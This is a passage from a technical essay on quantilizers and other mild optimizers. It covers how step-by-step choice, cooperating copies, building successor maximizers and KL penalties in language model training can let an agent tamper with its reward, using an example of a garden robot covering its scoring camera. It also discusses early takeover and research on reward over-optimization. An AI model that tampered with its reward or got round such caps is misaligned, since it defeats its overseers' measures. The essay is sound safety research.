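Suppose a task takes *T* steps. The base distribution's probability for a sequence of actions is the product of its probabilities for the separate steps, each given what has happened so far. At every step, the quantilizer's probability is at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. Multiplying the *T* inequalities together gives

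*Q*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T) ≤ (1/*q*)^*T* × *D*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T).

Chance events such as rain don't change this, because their probabilities are the same whichever agent is acting and so affect both sides equally. The two sides are equal when every action in the sequence falls entirely within the top fraction at its own step. The limit on expected hidden cost for the whole task also rises, from 1/*q* to (1/*q*)^*T* times *D*'s expected hidden cost. This factor reaches a million after six steps with *q* = 0.1 and after twenty with *q* = 0.5.

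### An intervention in six steps

To cover the camera on its pole, the robot has to find a piece of card, write "1.00" on it, fetch the ladder, lean it against the pole, climb up, and attach the card. Suppose the base distribution gives each of these six steps a probability of 0.1 once the earlier ones are done. The intervention probability *p* is then one in a million, and a policy-level quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 covers the camera at most once in a hundred thousand tasks.

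A step-level quantilizer with the same *q* may carry out the intervention every time. If covering the camera brings a reward of 1 and no honest morning brings as much, fixing the card ranks first at the top of the ladder. It has probability exactly 0.1 under *D*, so it fills the top tenth by itself and the agent is certain to do it. An agent that can predict this one step earlier gives climbing the ladder an expected reward of 1, so climbing fills the top tenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to finding the card. The whole intervention becomes a million times as likely, although no single step becomes more than ten times as likely.

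The result depends on how the agent predicts its own later choices. In the table, a morning without a completed intervention is worth 0.60 on average if *D* chooses the remaining steps.

| Latest step | Expected reward if *D* chooses the rest | Expected reward if the quantilizer chooses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Find a card | 0.600004 | 1.00 |
| Write on it | 0.60004 | 1.00 |
| Fetch the ladder | 0.6004 | 1.00 |
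| Lean it on the pole | 0.604 | 1.00 |
| Climb up | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Fix the card | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that forecasts with *D* has almost no reason to look for a card, and would probably start some honest job worth 0.65 instead. It would get near the camera only if the early steps were also useful for ordinary work, such as fetching a ladder to prune branches. This gives some protection, but it relies on the agent being wrong about what it will do next, and an agent that learns from experience how its mornings end would correct that mistake.

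A larger *q* slows the compounding without stopping it. At *q* = 0.2, each step of the intervention can have a probability of 0.5 if it ranks in the top fifth of actions, so the robot could complete the intervention once in 64 tasks. Drawing the whole sequence at once with the same *q* would limit this to once in 200,000. To keep every sequence within ten times its base probability, a step-level quantilizer needs a *q* of about 0.68 for six steps and 0.977 for a hundred, which is close to imitating the base distribution.

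Designers can still use step-by-step search to find good plans if they correct for its bias afterwards. The search proposes complete plans, and the agent accepts each one with a probability that offsets how much more often the search produces it than *D* would. The accepted plans then follow the policy-level distribution. This works only if the search proposes every plan in the top fraction reasonably often. If it misses most of the honest ones, the agent has to reject nearly all the others.

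### Repeated games

Quantilizing once per task also has a drawback when the task is long and repetitive. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces the same kind of choice repeatedly. To see how this can happen, suppose the robot works for a hundred mornings, and each morning's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The table compares three ways of quantilizing. Gains are in standard deviations of one morning's reward, and limits are multiples of the base distribution's figure.

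| Method | Average gain per morning | Limit on total hidden cost, if each morning's cost is separate | Limit on the probability of any hundred-morning sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw every morning, *q* = 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Draw once for all hundred, *q* = 0.1 | 0.18 | 10 | 10 |
| Draw every morning, *q* = 0.977 | 0.06 | 1.02 | 10 |

A single draw gains little because good and bad mornings largely cancel over a hundred days, so even the best tenth of the records are only slightly better than average. Drawing every morning gains ten times as much with the same limit on total expected cost, because each morning's expected cost is at most ten times the gardeners', and so is the sum. Taylor explored a favourable case of this kind, a series of independent games in which rewards and costs add up.

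But costs don't add up in this way when an intervention takes several mornings to prepare. Finding a card on Monday and fetching a ladder on Tuesday are each harmless alone, so limiting each morning's cost separately doesn't guard against the danger, and the designers have to rely on the last column. A single draw for a long period is also only a partial answer, because *p* rises with the length of the period.

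### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended the favourable case to tasks in which each action affects what the agent can do next. Kosoy described the method, quantilal control, in two April 2018 posts listed on GreaterWrong. It applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and assumes the agent knows how its actions move it from state to state.

Each state *s* has a known reward *R*(*s*) and a hidden penalty *P*(*s*), which is never negative. The penalty depends only on the state, not on how the agent got there. A run's total penalty is the sum of the penalties of the states it passes through, with later states counting for less. This is the method's version of the assumption that costs are independent. The designers don't know which states carry the penalty, only that it averages at most 1 under the base policy. A number η converts the penalty into units of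 reward.

Write *Z*_S(*s*) for the share of its time that the agent spends in a state, again giving less weight to later steps, and *Z*_D(*s*) for the base policy's share. As in Taylor's proof for a single choice, the worst opponent puts the whole penalty where the agent most exceeds the base policy. The agent's guaranteed result is therefore

Σ *Z*_S(*s*) *R*(*s*) − η × (largest value of *Z*_S(*s*) / *Z*_D(*s*)),

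and a quantilal policy is one that makes this as large as possible. For a single decision, the formula reduces to the guarantee that Carey uses, with η in place of *k* and 1/*q* as the largest ratio.

Because the formula compares time spent in states, the probabilities of separate steps no longer compound. Suppose the base policy spends a millionth of its time with the camera covered. A robot that always kept it covered would have a ratio of a million, no matter how many ordinary steps it took to get there. The expected hidden cost in the garden is η = 0.014, so the robot would lower its guarantee by 14,000 to gain a reward of at most 1.

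A quantilal policy usually isn't the same as sampling from the top of a list, because the agent can't divide its time among states as it likes. For example, it may have to cross the lawn to reach the tomatoes. But if the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor at each step, some best policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, finds the best guarantee in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy first gave a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the best policy as designers want, then one that finds it exactly. Ordinary planning in these processes also takes polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder. It also takes far less computation than the general agent for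 corrupted rewards, which has to evaluate every policy. A realistic task can still have an enormous number of states.

The assumption about penalties is hardest to satisfy when one early act secures all later reward. Suppose a state includes only the robot's position. Once the card is up, the robot can collect full reward by standing on the lawn all morning, but before then it might have stood in the same place while mowing. The harm depends on what the robot did earlier, so no penalty based on position alone can account for it.

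Designers can add "the card is up" to the description of each state, but each such addition doubles the number of states, so twenty would multiply it by about a million. The designers would also have to think of each lasting change in advance, which gives up one of quantilizing's main attractions. Quantilizing over whole policies needs no such list, because a policy's cost includes everything that follows from the policy.

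Permanent interventions also weaken the limit when the description is complete. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance each morning of doing something nobody can undo, and the robot's working life lasts a thousand mornings on average. The base policy then spends about 0.1% of its time in the aftermath, and a robot that intervened on its first morning would have a ratio of about 1,000. If the average were a million mornings, the base policy would spend about half its time in the aftermath, and the ratio would be only 2. The guarantee would still be correct, but the base policy would itself be dangerous, and the formula would do little to discourage an early takeover.

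Kosoy planned later work on environments that the agent has to learn about as it goes, states it can't fully observe, and traps it can't leave. Kosoy thought quantilizing might help with traps if the base policy has at most a small chance of falling into one.

### Many runs and many copies

A policy-level quantilizer that finishes one task will usually start another. Take the earlier case in which *p* is one in a million and *q* is 0.01, so that the agent intervenes in at most one run in ten thousand. If it reaches that limit and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one intervention in *n* runs is

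1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

This chance is about 1% after a hundred runs, 10% after a thousand and 63% after ten thousand. For ten thousand imitators, it would be about 1%. The calculation is the same whether one robot works ten thousand mornings or ten thousand robots work one morning each.

Whether the accumulated risk is acceptable depends on what an intervention does. A fleet that occasionally puts up a card loses a few mornings' work, and its losses stay proportional to the work it completes. But even one permanent takeover would be too many. To keep the chance of any intervention in ten thousand runs to about 1%, designers would have to limit the risk to one in a million per run, which takes 300 million clean draws to confirm at *q* = 0.01.

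Copies of an agent are rarely independent. If they use the same random numbers and face the same situation, they may all intervene on the same morning. They also share any mistake in the designers' estimate of *p*. Cooperation between copies can also bring back the compounding, for example if six robots each take one of the six steps towards covering the camera. If each robot ranks its own actions by the fleet's reward and expects the others to do their part, the intervention is again certain at *q* = 0.1. Drawing one joint policy for the whole fleet would restore the limit of 1/*q*, but the gain per robot would be small, as it was with a single draw for a hundred mornings.

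Operators can weaken the limit by choosing among an agent's plans. If the agent draws five plans independently and the operator carries out the one with the highest expected reward, an intervention can be up to 5/*q* times as likely as under *D*. Someone who keeps asking for new plans until one looks impressive effectively lowers *q*.

### Building or calling a maximizer

A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer, as a satisficer may well do. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor replies that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, because high reward alone can't make a plan likely. If a policy drawn from the base distribution delegates to a maximizer with probability *d*, a policy-level quantilizer does so with probability at most *d*/*q*, even if delegating would earn more reward than any other plan.

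The reply is sound when *d* is tiny, as it surely is for gardeners. It is weaker for office work and programming, where people routinely use optimizing software. Most of that software is harmless because it solves a narrow problem, such as finding the shortest delivery route. But suppose designers build the base distribution from the records of programmers who hand 5% of their tasks to an AI agent that maximizes a score. If delegated tasks score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 will delegate every task. The programmers may have limited the risk by checking the agent's results, but the quantilizer will check them only if the plans it samples include checking.

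A step-level quantilizer is more exposed because each step towards delegation may be ordinary by itself. Programmers often install a software package, write a scoring function, start a search, or let a program act on its own output. An agent that ranks each of these steps by later reward could take them in sequence far more often than programmers do.

Demski and Garrabrant raise a broader objection about successors. A design "tiles" if agents with that design build successors that share it. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizing tiles, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its design. It may even rank building a less cautious successor higher, since such a successor usually has higher expected proxy reward.

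Suppose every available plan builds a successor. Under the base distribution, 90% of the successors are 0.1-quantilizers, 9% are 0.01-quantilizers and 1% are maximizers. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the maximizers first and the 0.01-quantilizers next, and these two groups fill its top 10%. It therefore builds a maximizer 10% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer 90% of the time. If the 0.01-quantilizer faces the same choice, it always builds a maximizer, because its top 1% contains nothing else. The safeguard is lost within two generations, although the original designers would build a maximizer only 1% of the time.

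Real plans rarely consist only of building successors, so the decline would normally be slower. Taylor's inequality also still holds for the first draw. If designers count everything a successor does as part of the cost of the plan that created it, the original quantilizer's expected cost is still at most 1/*q* times that of *D*. But they would then have to estimate how much harm agents built by trusted people might do over their whole existence, including through any agents those agents build. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that for capable AI systems.

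Ideally, designers could prove that a quantilizer would build only successors it had good reason to trust. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the formal results on this kind of trust apply only to limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which aim for an acceptable threshold. One obstacle is that an agent can end up with inconsistent beliefs if it trusts its successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning.

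A more practical precaution is to remove plans that build or call other agents from the base distribution, since a quantilizer never takes an action with zero probability under *D*. Designers would have to recognize those plans, and some may contain no reference to another agent. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search through a rich enough space of possibilities can turn up an optimizer that nobody set out to build.

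## Do methods used on language models give the same protection?

Best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers, protects against interventions almost as well as a quantilizer. The penalties on KL divergence that developers usually apply when they train language models protect much less. Each method limits how far a model's answers depart from those of an earlier version of the model. That earlier version serves as the base distribution *D*, and one draw from *D* is a complete answer. At the same distance from *D*, a limit on KL divergence can permit interventions thousands of times as often as a quantilizer would.

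None of these methods makes *D* safer. A language model may intervene more often than the people it learned from, and staying close to the model does not correct this.

### Best-of-*n* sampling

In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model generates *n* answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is trained on people's preferences, and its score is the proxy reward.

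As with the maximizer that picked from a list of random draws, no answer can become more than *n* times as likely as under *D*, which is the cap for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. If interventions outrank every honest answer, the system returns one whenever it draws one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at one in a million and *n* = 100, this is 0.01%, the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer.

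Best-of-*n* has no sharp threshold, however. With a hundred draws, about 63% of its answers come from the top 1% of *D*, and the rest are lower because no draw landed in the top 1%. If rewards follow a bell curve, the average gain is 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for the quantilizer. This fits Taylor's theorem that no strategy with the same cap can earn more proxy reward than the quantilizer. Best-of-100 is slightly safer when interventions are common. If *p* is 1%, a 0.01-quantilizer always intervenes, while best-of-100 does so 63% of the time.

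The cap covers a single selection. If developers trained a model to imitate its own best-of-10 answers and did this six times in a row, an answer could become a million times as likely as it was at the start.

### Penalties for leaving the base distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model itself to earn a high score from the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from *D*, so the model *S* maximizes

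expected proxy reward − β × KL(*S* ‖ *D*),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy's probability ratios are proportional to exp(*U*(*a*) / β), so they grow exponentially with proxy reward.

Another option is to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared gap between the probability ratio and 1:

χ²(*S* ‖ *D*) = Σ *D*(*a*) (*S*(*a*) / *D*(*a*) − 1)².

Chi-squared divergence penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does because it squares them. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that as the logarithm of the ratio rises, the KL penalty on an action grows linearly and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. Suppose a model raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to 1%. This adds about 0.08 nats of KL divergence, under 2% of the KL divergence between a 0.01-quantilizer and *D*. It adds about 100 to the chi-squared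 divergence, which is about the same as the quantilizer's total chi-squared divergence from *D*.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. It drops every answer that scores below some threshold λ, and above the threshold the probability ratio is

(*U*(*a*) − λ) / β.

This is much like a quantilizer, except that the ratio rises linearly above the threshold instead of staying at 1/*q*. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, an intervention becomes at most 11 times as likely as under *D*. A KL penalty with the same β allows a ratio of up to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000.

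A chi-squared penalty therefore gives the same kind of cap as a quantilizer if rewards have a ceiling the agent cannot tamper with. The definition of the penalty used here includes a factor of one half that Laidlaw and colleagues leave out, so the same β is twice as strict in their version.

### The same distance, different risks

To compare the agents directly, suppose that *p* is one in a million, that interventions bring far more reward than anything else, and that each agent may go exactly as far from *D* as a 0.01-quantilizer does. How often could each agent intervene?

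The quantilizer's chance of intervening is *p* / *q*, or 0.01%.

Every answer it gives has a probability ratio of 100, so its KL divergence from *D* is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Now consider an agent that may depart from *D* by 4.6 nats in any way it likes. To intervene as often as possible, it should raise the probability of interventions to some value *s* and leave all other answers in their original proportions, since changing those would use up divergence for nothing. Its divergence is then

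*s* log(*s* / *p*) + (1 − *s*) log((1 − *s*) / (1 − *p*)).

At *s* = 0.38, the first term is about 4.9 and the second about −0.3, for a total of 4.6. The KL limit therefore permits an intervention 38% of the time.

For the chi-squared limit, the quantilizer has a ratio of 100 on 1% of *D* and a ratio of 0 on the other 99%. Its chi-squared divergence is 0.01 × 99² + 0.99 × 1² = 99. An agent that raises only the interventions has a divergence of almost exactly (*s* − *p*)² / *p*. Setting this equal to 99 gives

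*s* ≈ √(99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.01,

so the chi-squared limit permits an intervention about 1% of the time. Including the factor of one half would change nothing here, because it halves the quantilizer's distance too.

Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence from *D* of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it is as far from *D* as the quantilizer when *n* = 271. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a base distribution that is a million times safer.

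| Method | Distance from *D* | Highest chance, *p* = 1 in 10⁶ | Highest chance, *p* = 1 in 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01-quantilizer | 4.6 nats; χ² of 99 | 0.01% | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| Best-of-271 | 4.6 nats | 0.03% | 1 in 4 × 10⁹ |
| Chi-squared limit | χ² of 99 | 1% | 0.001% |
| KL limit | 4.6 nats | 38% | 18% |

Making *D* a million times safer cuts the quantilizer's risk by a factor of a million and the chi-squared limit's risk by a factor of a thousand, but it only halves the KL limit's risk. The KL limit permits intervention with a probability of roughly log(1/*q*) / log(1/*p*), which changes slowly as *p* falls. Designers who depend on a KL limit therefore gain little from the work of finding a base distribution that hardly ever intervenes.

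### How much the size of the reward matters

The 1% and 38% figures are maximums, which an agent reaches only if interventions score so highly that using its whole allowance on them maximizes proxy reward. To see what happens when interventions score lower, suppose honest rewards follow a bell curve and all interventions have the same reward, measured in standard deviations above the honest average. Each agent maximizes proxy reward within its allowance.

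| Reward of an intervention | 0.01-quantilizer | Chi-squared limit | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 3% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |

An intervention with a reward of 5 already outranks nearly every honest answer. Raising the reward further doesn't increase the risk with a quantilizer or best-of-*n*, because both use only the ranking. Under the other two limits, the agent intervenes more often as the false reward grows. This difference matters because tampering can produce enormous rewards, as it did in the apple-collecting task.

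A ceiling on rewards would help the KL-limited agent considerably, but only if the ceiling were close to what the agent can get without intervening. With a loose ceiling of 10 standard deviations, the agent still intervenes a third of the time.

### What over-optimized reward models show

Experiments on language models have mostly measured how an answer's real quality changes as a model optimizes an imperfect score, a less dramatic problem than an agent intervening in its own reward. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-series language models against the proxies and tracked the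 gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed the formula

gold score = *d* (*a* − *bd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the score starts at zero, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *a* / (2*b*) and is back at zero at twice that value. Going four times as far in KL divergence as the best stopping point therefore wipes out the whole gain. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then checked its prediction at *n* = 60,000. With *p* at one in a million, selection that strong could return an intervention almost 6% of the time.

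Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same effect. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty's effect resembled that of stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal, as in the extreme case of the agent that intervenes 38% of the time.

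Some later methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimize, and that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fits them well. The paper uses GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

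More recent work asks how far from *D* a given amount of data can justify going. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared them in up to 300,000 pairs. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

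where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL limit. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Their theory suggests setting the KL limit near the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. In their largest dataset, that number is 300 if each comparison is informative only about its own prompt, and 300,000 if each is fully informative about every prompt. The limit would then be between 5.7 and 12.6 nats. If *p* is one in a million, the lower limit would permit interventions up to 46% of the time and the higher limit up to 93%.

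This doesn't contradict the rule, which assumes that answers' true rewards follow a bell curve, is meant to give the best average, and doesn't account for very rare, disastrous answers. But it does mean that a KL limit chosen to avoid ordinary over-optimization may be far too loose to prevent interventions. Average gold scores wouldn't reveal the problem, since a few thousand test answers would probably contain no interventions until training had made them more likely.

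### When reward errors have heavy tails

A reward model's errors have a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn as much proxy reward as you like, while staying as close to *D* in KL divergence as you like, with true reward no better than *D*'s.

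Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead raises the chance of an error above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, it also adds at least 10, but with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. As the policy goes further into the tail, it needs less divergence to get the same increase in reward.

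A chi-squared limit prevents this here, because the two changes would require chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. The limit works whenever the errors have a finite variance. A cap on the probability ratio requires only that they have a finite average. For example, a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that one-in-a-billion chance to at most one in ten million.

That doesn't make quantilizing useful when errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose *q* shrinks as the threshold rises. If the errors are unrelated to true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the chosen answers falls back to *D*'s average as the threshold rises, because the agent is selecting almost entirely for errors rather than quality. If the errors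 have very light tails and true reward has no ceiling, the average keeps rising.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, then used a search algorithm to find texts that scored unusually well. Most results were consistent with light tails. A policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats away from the original language model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.03.

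This is reassuring about those two reward models but less relevant to interventions, because even if a reward model that scores text has light-tailed errors, an agent can make the equipment that stores its score show any number. Interventions also break the assumption that errors are unrelated to true reward, since they have the largest errors and possibly the worst effects. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new misspecification. For example, a stock-trading agent whose rewards are capped has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

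### Does a chi-squared limit work better in practice?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-*n* gets worse once *n* is too large. Their bound uses ε², the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers, meaning those drawn from *D*. The shortfall in true reward, compared with some good reference policy, is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first falls as *n* grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second, √(*n*ε²), rises with *n* because a larger sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

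The second term follows from the cap on probability ratios. If no ratio exceeds *n*, the average squared ratio under *D* is at most *n*, and a standard inequality then limits the average error to √(*n*ε²). This bound is loose for interventions. If the reward model is wrong by 1 on interventions and right about everything else, ε² equals *p*. For *n* = 100, the bound is √(100 × 0.000001), or 1%, but the chance that best-of-100 returns an intervention is 0.01%. The chi-squared limit gave the same 1% earlier because the inequality uses only the average squared ratio, which is all that a chi-squared limit controls.

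Their alternative to best-of-*n* applies the chi-squared penalty when the model answers, without retraining. The system draws many answers, uses their scores to estimate the threshold λ, and accepts a new draw with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. Drawing more answers brings the result closer to the intended distribution without making the selection stronger, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as *n* grows.

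The researchers compared the two methods on several test sets, using up to 8,192 answers per question. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the researchers report the chi-squared method at its best setting. The chi-squared method's advantage therefore seems to be mainly that it avoids damage when the reward model is poor.

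Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in training. In their RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives median true rewards over five runs for this test and their tomato-watering task, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Method | RLHF | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 2.35 |
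| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | – | 9.07 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | – | 9.17 |

In RLHF, using either penalty mattered far more than choosing between KL and chi-squared. The gap between them was 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27. In the tomato task, the chi-squared penalty did much better than the KL penalty, but only when it covered the states the robot reached, either alone or together with the actions it took there.

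The same pattern appears in a simulation of insulin dosing. Penalizing changes in the dose at each moment didn't improve on the base policy with either divergence, because slightly smaller doses added up to very different blood sugar levels over time. Penalizing changes in the whole pattern of states and actions cut the losses by about a third. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools, for the same reason that choosing anew at each step can undo a quantilizer's bound.

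### Would training find a rare intervention?

The limits describe what an agent may do, but training may not bring it to those limits. Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, make answers more likely when they score above average. An answer the model almost never gives has little effect on training.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a version of this. They compare two training runs that start from the same model. One uses the true reward and the other uses a proxy that is wrong only about some set of improbable answers. If the initial probability of that set is at most

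2ε / (Δ exp(10*B*²*T*)),

the two models' answer distributions stay within ε of each other (in total variation distance) until time *T*. Here Δ is the largest error in the proxy, and *B* is the largest size of the features that describe an answer.

The result covers only a single prompt with a finite number of possible answers, a simple model that scores each answer from fixed features, and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The initial probability must also be exponentially small in the length of training. With *B* = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, a set with an initial probability of one in a million meets this condition only up to *T* = 0.92. If answers share no features, the odds between two answers can change by a factor of at most 2.5 in that time, so the guarantee covers only the very start of training.

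In practice, the protection may last much longer than the guarantee. If answers share no features, the push each answer gets from its own score is proportional to its current probability, so an intervention that starts at one in a million gets only a tiny push at first. Shang and colleagues also prove that training can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on a fairly high-scoring answer if the top-scoring one starts out rare enough. Designers would want this to happen if the fairly high-scoring answer is honest work and the top-scoring one is an intervention.

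But this only delays the intervention, which still has the highest proxy reward. Training also uses sampled answers rather than an exact gradient, so a run that draws ten million answers will include a one-in-a-million intervention about ten times, and may reinforce it each time. If interventions share features with successful honest answers, they could become more likely before the model has produced any. And the argument requires interventions to be improbable at the start, but they often weren't in published tests of models already trained by reinforcement learning.

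The researchers also tried to apply the idea by training four language models with 13 reward models and testing which measures of a reward model's accuracy best predicted the improvement in true reward. Giving less weight to errors about improbable answers didn't consistently improve the prediction. Ignoring errors about answers that score below the model's average usually did, but the correlation between measured accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4.

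### What current training relies on

The standard RLHF method still optimizes a policy against a reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026). In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that the reference is typically the model after it has learned from human demonstrations. The penalty is meant to stop the trained model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model and to keep training stable.

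Shang and colleagues describe the penalty as optional in reinforcement learning for language models generally, which includes training on mathematics and programming tasks that a program can grade. None of these works reports what penalties the leading AI companies use on their newest models, so it is unclear how far those models are from their reference models, or whether that distance is limited for all of them.

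Training algorithms such as PPO also restrict how much one update can change the policy, but only relative to the policy just before that update, so they don't limit the total distance from *D*. If each update could raise an answer's probability by 20%, 76 updates could make it a million times as likely. Best-of-*n* does have a cap, and Huang and colleagues describe it as widely used in training the most advanced models, but the cap no longer applies to a model that is trained further.

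In all the language-model experiments in this section, the score came from a reward model or answer key that the model's output could not alter, so they tested whether a model exploits a flawed score but not whether it would take over or falsify the scoring process. The closest test of such tampering is the tomato task, where a robot falsifies what it observes by standing in a sprinkler, but that task takes place in a small grid world without a language model. The figures of 0.01%, 1% and 38% therefore come from mathematics alone, and nobody has yet measured how often a language model under each limit would tamper with its reward if it could.

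## Do other kinds of mild optimization avoid interventions?

Other kinds of mild optimization don't reliably avoid interventions. A satisficer's rule doesn't keep it from choosing one, and neither does the rule of a basic aspiration-based agent, which aims for a set amount of reward instead of a large one. Soft optimization relies on the same cap on probability ratios as a quantilizer. A pessimistic agent could avoid unprecedented interventions for as long as it operates, but nobody knows how to build a capable one, and once an intervention has happened, the agent might repeat it without limit.

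All four are forms of mild optimization, meaning they seek good results without searching for the best possible ones. GreaterWrong's reference page *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent that is asked to paint one car pink and stops once it has done so, instead of filling galaxies with pink cars.

### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected reward reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, four of the garden's ten actions qualify: the card, the pesticide, the pipe and the diseased branches. The rule doesn't rank them, so the choice depends on how the agent searches. An agent that checks the actions in random order until one qualifies will put up the card a quarter of the time. An agent that uses an ordinary optimizer to find an acceptable action will probably put it up every morning. *Aspiration-Based Designs 2: Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* points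 out that maximizing is one way to satisfice. An agent can also satisfice by building a maximizer.

Changing the threshold doesn't fix this. At 0.95, only the card qualifies. At 0.40, everything does, including the card.

A satisficer is safer if it samples from the base distribution *D* until an acceptable action comes up. It is then a quantilizer whose *q* is the share of *D* at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, that share is 20%, so the agent puts up the card on 5% of mornings. Benjamin Kolb (2025), in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal without results, plans to build quantilizers for reinforcement learning this way. But designers who set a threshold may not know what *q* they have chosen, and a slightly higher threshold can make *q* much smaller.

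### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues have developed agents that try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, which they call an aspiration. More of the quantity need not be better. In their example, a household robot has to buy an average of 2.5 apples per trip.

The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. It always arrives before closing time if it walks, but on only two trips out of three if it takes the bus. The robot first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get after each action.

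| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Target for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each step, the robot then does the following:

1. It gives each action a target, which is the current target if the action's range includes it and the nearest end of the range if not.
2. It picks one action with a target at or below the current one, and one with a target at or above it. Any method of picking will do.
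3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their average target equal the current one.
4. It acts, sees which state it has reached, and sets a new target at the same relative position in that state's range.

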